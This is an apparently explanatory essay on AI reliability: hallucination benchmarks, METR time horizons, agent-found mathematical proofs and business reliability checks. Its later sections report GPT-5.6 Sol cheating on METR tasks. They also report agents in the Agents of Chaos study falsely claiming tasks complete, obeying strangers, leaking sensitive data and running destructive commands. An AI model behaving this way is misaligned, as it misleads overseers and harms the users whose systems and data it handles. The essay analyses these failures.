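*AA-Omniscience*, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. In recent results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68 percent of the questions correctly. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as in the test's original design, Fable 5.1 got about 22 percent of the questions wrong and declined most of the other 10 percent.

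The hallucination rate in this test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't get right. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong guesses would have a rate of 100 percent, although only a tenth of its answers were false. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) quoted rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Companies have since replaced all three models. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the newer results. In an earlier set from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. That fits OpenAI's point about small models, but a model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything.

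OpenAI's own figures are far lower, but they come from a different measurement. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and changed it to 2 percent later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also revised the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance.

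Models also still make mistakes on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly on every attempt. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). It therefore failed at least once on about one question in 13, and a shortage of computing steps is unlikely to be the reason.

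## How have AI agents done on complex tasks since the paper?

Since the Sikkas posted their paper, AI agents have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, even though they were built on models that fail on one easy question in 13. Other agents have told people that work was finished when it wasn't.

### What an agent adds to a model

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* explains that an agent can break its goal into steps, run several subagents at once, query databases, write code and correct its own errors as it works.

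Suppose two files each hold a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and a user asks an agent for their product. Typed into a prompt, the tables would take at least 200 million tokens, far more than the models in the earlier comparison accept. But the agent doesn't need to read them. It can write this program in the language Python:

```
import numpy as np
A = np.load("a.npy")
B = np.load("b.npy")
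np.save("c.npy", A @ B)
```

The program is about 50 tokens long. If the request is another 100, a model the size of Llama-3.2-3B performs roughly a trillion operations to read the request and write the program. The computer's processor then does a trillion multiplications and about as many additions, which takes perhaps 20 seconds on a good laptop. For tables with ten times as many rows and columns, the processor would do a thousand times as much work and need far more memory, but the program would be the same. Theorem 1 covers agents, but N² · d doesn't include the processor's arithmetic.

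Running code also gives the agent feedback. If the first file doesn't exist, Python stops with an error message, and the model can look for the right file and try again. A few more lines of code could test the product with Freivalds's random check. Twenty rounds take 6 billion multiplications, less than 1 percent of the work of computing the product. However, if the file contains last year's figures, no error message appears, and the answer is useless even though the arithmetic is correct.

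Retries can make up for a low success rate if the agent can recognise success. If an agent succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten. But without a test for success, it can't tell which of its ten answers to hand over.

### Added components, according to the Sikkas and their critics

Outside its theorem, "Hallucination Stations" accepts much of this. It concedes that several models working together can do more than one, and cites the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. It credits both with the view that intelligence is collective and can emerge from parts that are not themselves intelligent.

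Vishal Sikka told Wired that components built around a model can overcome its limits, and in another interview he recommended companion bots that check a model's work. This advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that one agent generally can't check another, unless the companion is more than a second language model, such as Python or Lean. Sikka's company, Vianai, has an interest in the answer because it sells hila, an AI system that lets business users ask questions about their company's data.

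ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, dismissed the paper as irrelevant to its products. Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience* reports that the company's Amit Zavery said its agents rely less on a language model than the ones the Sikkas examined. The company describes the model as a small component compared with what it has learned from 20 years and 80 billion runs of its customers' workflows.

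Unlike experience, ordinary software adds computing steps. If a model only identifies the customer and a fixed program calculates the refund, the Sikkas' limit can apply only to the identification. Theorem 1 has no exception for agents where the model plays a small part, so Zavery is contradicting the theorem as written. He is right on this point, but he was also defending a product, and a sound design doesn't show that the agents make few mistakes.

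### How long a task can agents finish?

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task six times. The measure, called an agent's 50 percent time horizon, is how long professionals take on tasks that METR expects the agent to complete in half of its attempts.

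METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure comes from fitting an S-shaped curve to the results. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success on a 12-hour task, 80 percent on a 3-hour task and 20 percent on a 48-hour task. For a 99 percent chance, the task would have to be about 7 minutes long. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

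The estimates rose quickly after the paper came out, but they also became less precise:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring |

The range for Opus 4.6 comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, which also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster says they had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, though the forecaster didn't take that figure literally. The test has few very long tasks, and for many of those the time a human would need is a guess.

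METR had already noted the shortage of hard tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. Metavert reports that the model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table, and the test has too few long tasks to measure them well.

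METR also measures tasks by how long they take a person, while the Sikkas count computational steps. Multiplying two tables, each with a thousand rows and columns, takes a billion multiplications by the textbook method, but a programmer needs only a minute to have a computer do it. Finding a fault in a large program can take a person a day and involve hardly any arithmetic. A long time horizon therefore doesn't contradict a theorem about n³ steps, but it does contradict the claim that agents can't do functional work, since many of METR's tasks are the kind that companies pay software engineers to do.

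Vishal Sikka's remark that agents can't be reliable holds up better. On METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

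### Ten thousand agents and a whirling fluid

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in finite time.

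OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning ever faster while its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the enormous terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

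OpenAI started the run on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The run used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down.

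The agents also worked on easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and have it checked.

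The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. That is as much text as about a million GPT-6 Astra answers of maximum length. Even if each token took only as much computation as one from Llama-3.2-3B, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 14,000 times the number of routes through 20 cities. The real total must be far higher, because the model is surely much larger than Llama.

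The Sikkas argued that reasoning models have too small a token budget for many complex tasks. In this run, the budget depended on how much OpenAI was willing to spend. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $1 per 20,000 tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, which is more than most companies can spend on one task.

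The Sikkas also list the Navier–Stokes equations as an example of a computation that takes cubic time or longer. They mean simulating a flow, which is a different task from proving a theorem about one. A simulation on a grid with 1,000 points in each direction has to update a billion points at every time step. A proof can cover infinitely many points in a single line, so the solution doesn't show that a language model could do the simulation by itself. An agent would run ordinary simulation software for that.

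Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, decided that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising one, and moved ideas between groups.

Credit is also in dispute. The rumour concerned work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out.

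### A proof on the third day

Two months later, an agent system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, with speed measured by how many times a computer has to look at its input. Shor's quantum method for factoring numbers needs few looks because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern, which random inputs almost never have.

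Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned the question into one about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at a string of bits T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ between 0 and 1 always changes f by 0.5. A bit's influence is the square of the change in f when that bit is flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. An ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first. f is between 0.6 and 0.9 if x₄ is 1, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if x₄ is 0.

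The conjecture was that every such polynomial whose value varies more than slightly has a bit with a sizeable influence, however many bits there are. The ordinary computer can then keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest barely matter. This lets it estimate the quantum computer's answer for most inputs without exponentially more looks. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that, as a result, a quantum computer can save exponentially many looks on a yes-or-no question only if the input has structure.

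PSI's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run, and the Lean proof checker verified it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. The final version shows that a polynomial of degree d whose values vary by a fixed amount has a bit with an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026), one of the two people behind the conjecture, says he believes the proof because Lean has certified it and human experts have gone through it and understood it. He doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it. This matters for the Sikkas' argument because a model with a large system around it has much more computation available than a bare model. He also thinks it very likely that people would have found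 a proof given some more years.

New results have been hard to keep up with. When a proof of the exact exponent for matrix multiplication came out later in November, Aaronson wrote that Alpöge and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt like last week's news.

### What these successes can refute

These results contradict any sensible reading of "incapable of doing functional work." Gizmodo's headline that agents were about to hit a mathematical wall also looks wrong. Between January and November 2026, agents went from finishing a few hours of programming to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

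The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't refute the Sikkas' narrower claim. A model with no tools and a limit of 128,000 output tokens still can't list a million strings. Each agent in the Navier–Stokes run produced its tokens one pass at a time, and there is no evidence that any single pass did more computation than usual. The proof came from combining an enormous number of passes with tools and a way to keep the best ideas.

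The two proofs also don't establish how often agents succeed. OpenAI had agents try all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, though it moved agents away from the others before they had finished. Failed attempts at a proof cost money but do little other harm, because the proof checker Lean rejects them. A system that is wrong 99 times and right once can still deliver a reliable answer if it has such a checker, but someone who asks an agent to reorganise an inbox usually doesn't have one.

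### When computation does run short

A shortage of computation shows most clearly when a model works without written reasoning or tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra on short questions that it had to answer immediately, and estimated its time horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour. This range is rough because it relies on adding ten imaginary tests with longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. A commenter found that assumption unreasonable and thought the true figure could be higher.

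Astra got 31 percent of its sudoku answers right and 15 percent on kenken, a similar puzzle with arithmetic clues. An ordinary program can solve a typical sudoku with far fewer operations than a large model performs for one token, so N² · d doesn't explain the failures. The proved limits on depth are a more likely explanation. Solving a sudoku can take a long chain of deductions, because each digit narrows the choices for others, and a single pass has only a fixed number of layers to make them. Too little training in solving such puzzles without writing out any steps could also be part of the reason.

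### Work that agents report as finished

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, files, a lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands on a computer. The researchers made some harmless requests and others meant to make the agents misbehave.

The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed it hadn't.

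A shortage of computation is a poor explanation for these false reports, because an agent can check whether a file is gone with one short command that lists the folder's contents. The agents may not have looked, or their training may have taught them that a task normally ends with a report of success. Obeying a stranger is a failure of judgement about who may give orders, though it could also happen because nobody had told the agent clearly whom to obey.

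*Agents of Chaos* is a collection of cases, so it can't show how common such failures are. The researchers were also looking for failures, and the study appeared in February 2026, several generations of models ago.

A shortage of computation may contribute indirectly to GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks, if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't complete honestly within its token limit. Even then, it could report in one sentence that it had reached the limit. Whether a model reports failure or breaks the rules depends largely on what its training rewarded.

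### Reliability in business use

Companies often try to make language models more reliable by adding checks, such as asking several times and taking a vote or having the model correct itself. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six such methods. Voting and self-correction only identified doubtful records and held them back, without correcting the wrong answers.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices and gets 900 right. A checker holds back 150 of them, including 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 850 that get through, 840 are right, so accuracy rises from 90 to almost 99 percent. But the company now has 840 correct records instead of 900, and someone has to go through the other 150 by hand. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield, the amount of usable output the system delivers, as well as accuracy.

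Holding back doubtful records can still be worthwhile, because a wrong payment may cost far more than a few minutes of an employee's time, and the employee can often correct the record. But a company that uses these checks will still need staff to review the records that are held back.

InfoQ also found that deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules, did better than paid models. A program can add up the items on an invoice and compare the sum with the total, or look up a supplier's account number in a database instead of having a model generate it. These checks take very little computation, but they follow the same rule every time and draw on information the model may not have.

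The first step, in which the model extracts data from the documents, limited the yield of the whole system. Copying a due date from an invoice takes almost no computation, but a model can miss the date because of a bad scan or confuse it with the delivery date. If the due date is missing from the record, a vote among later models can't restore it, and someone has to go back to the invoice.
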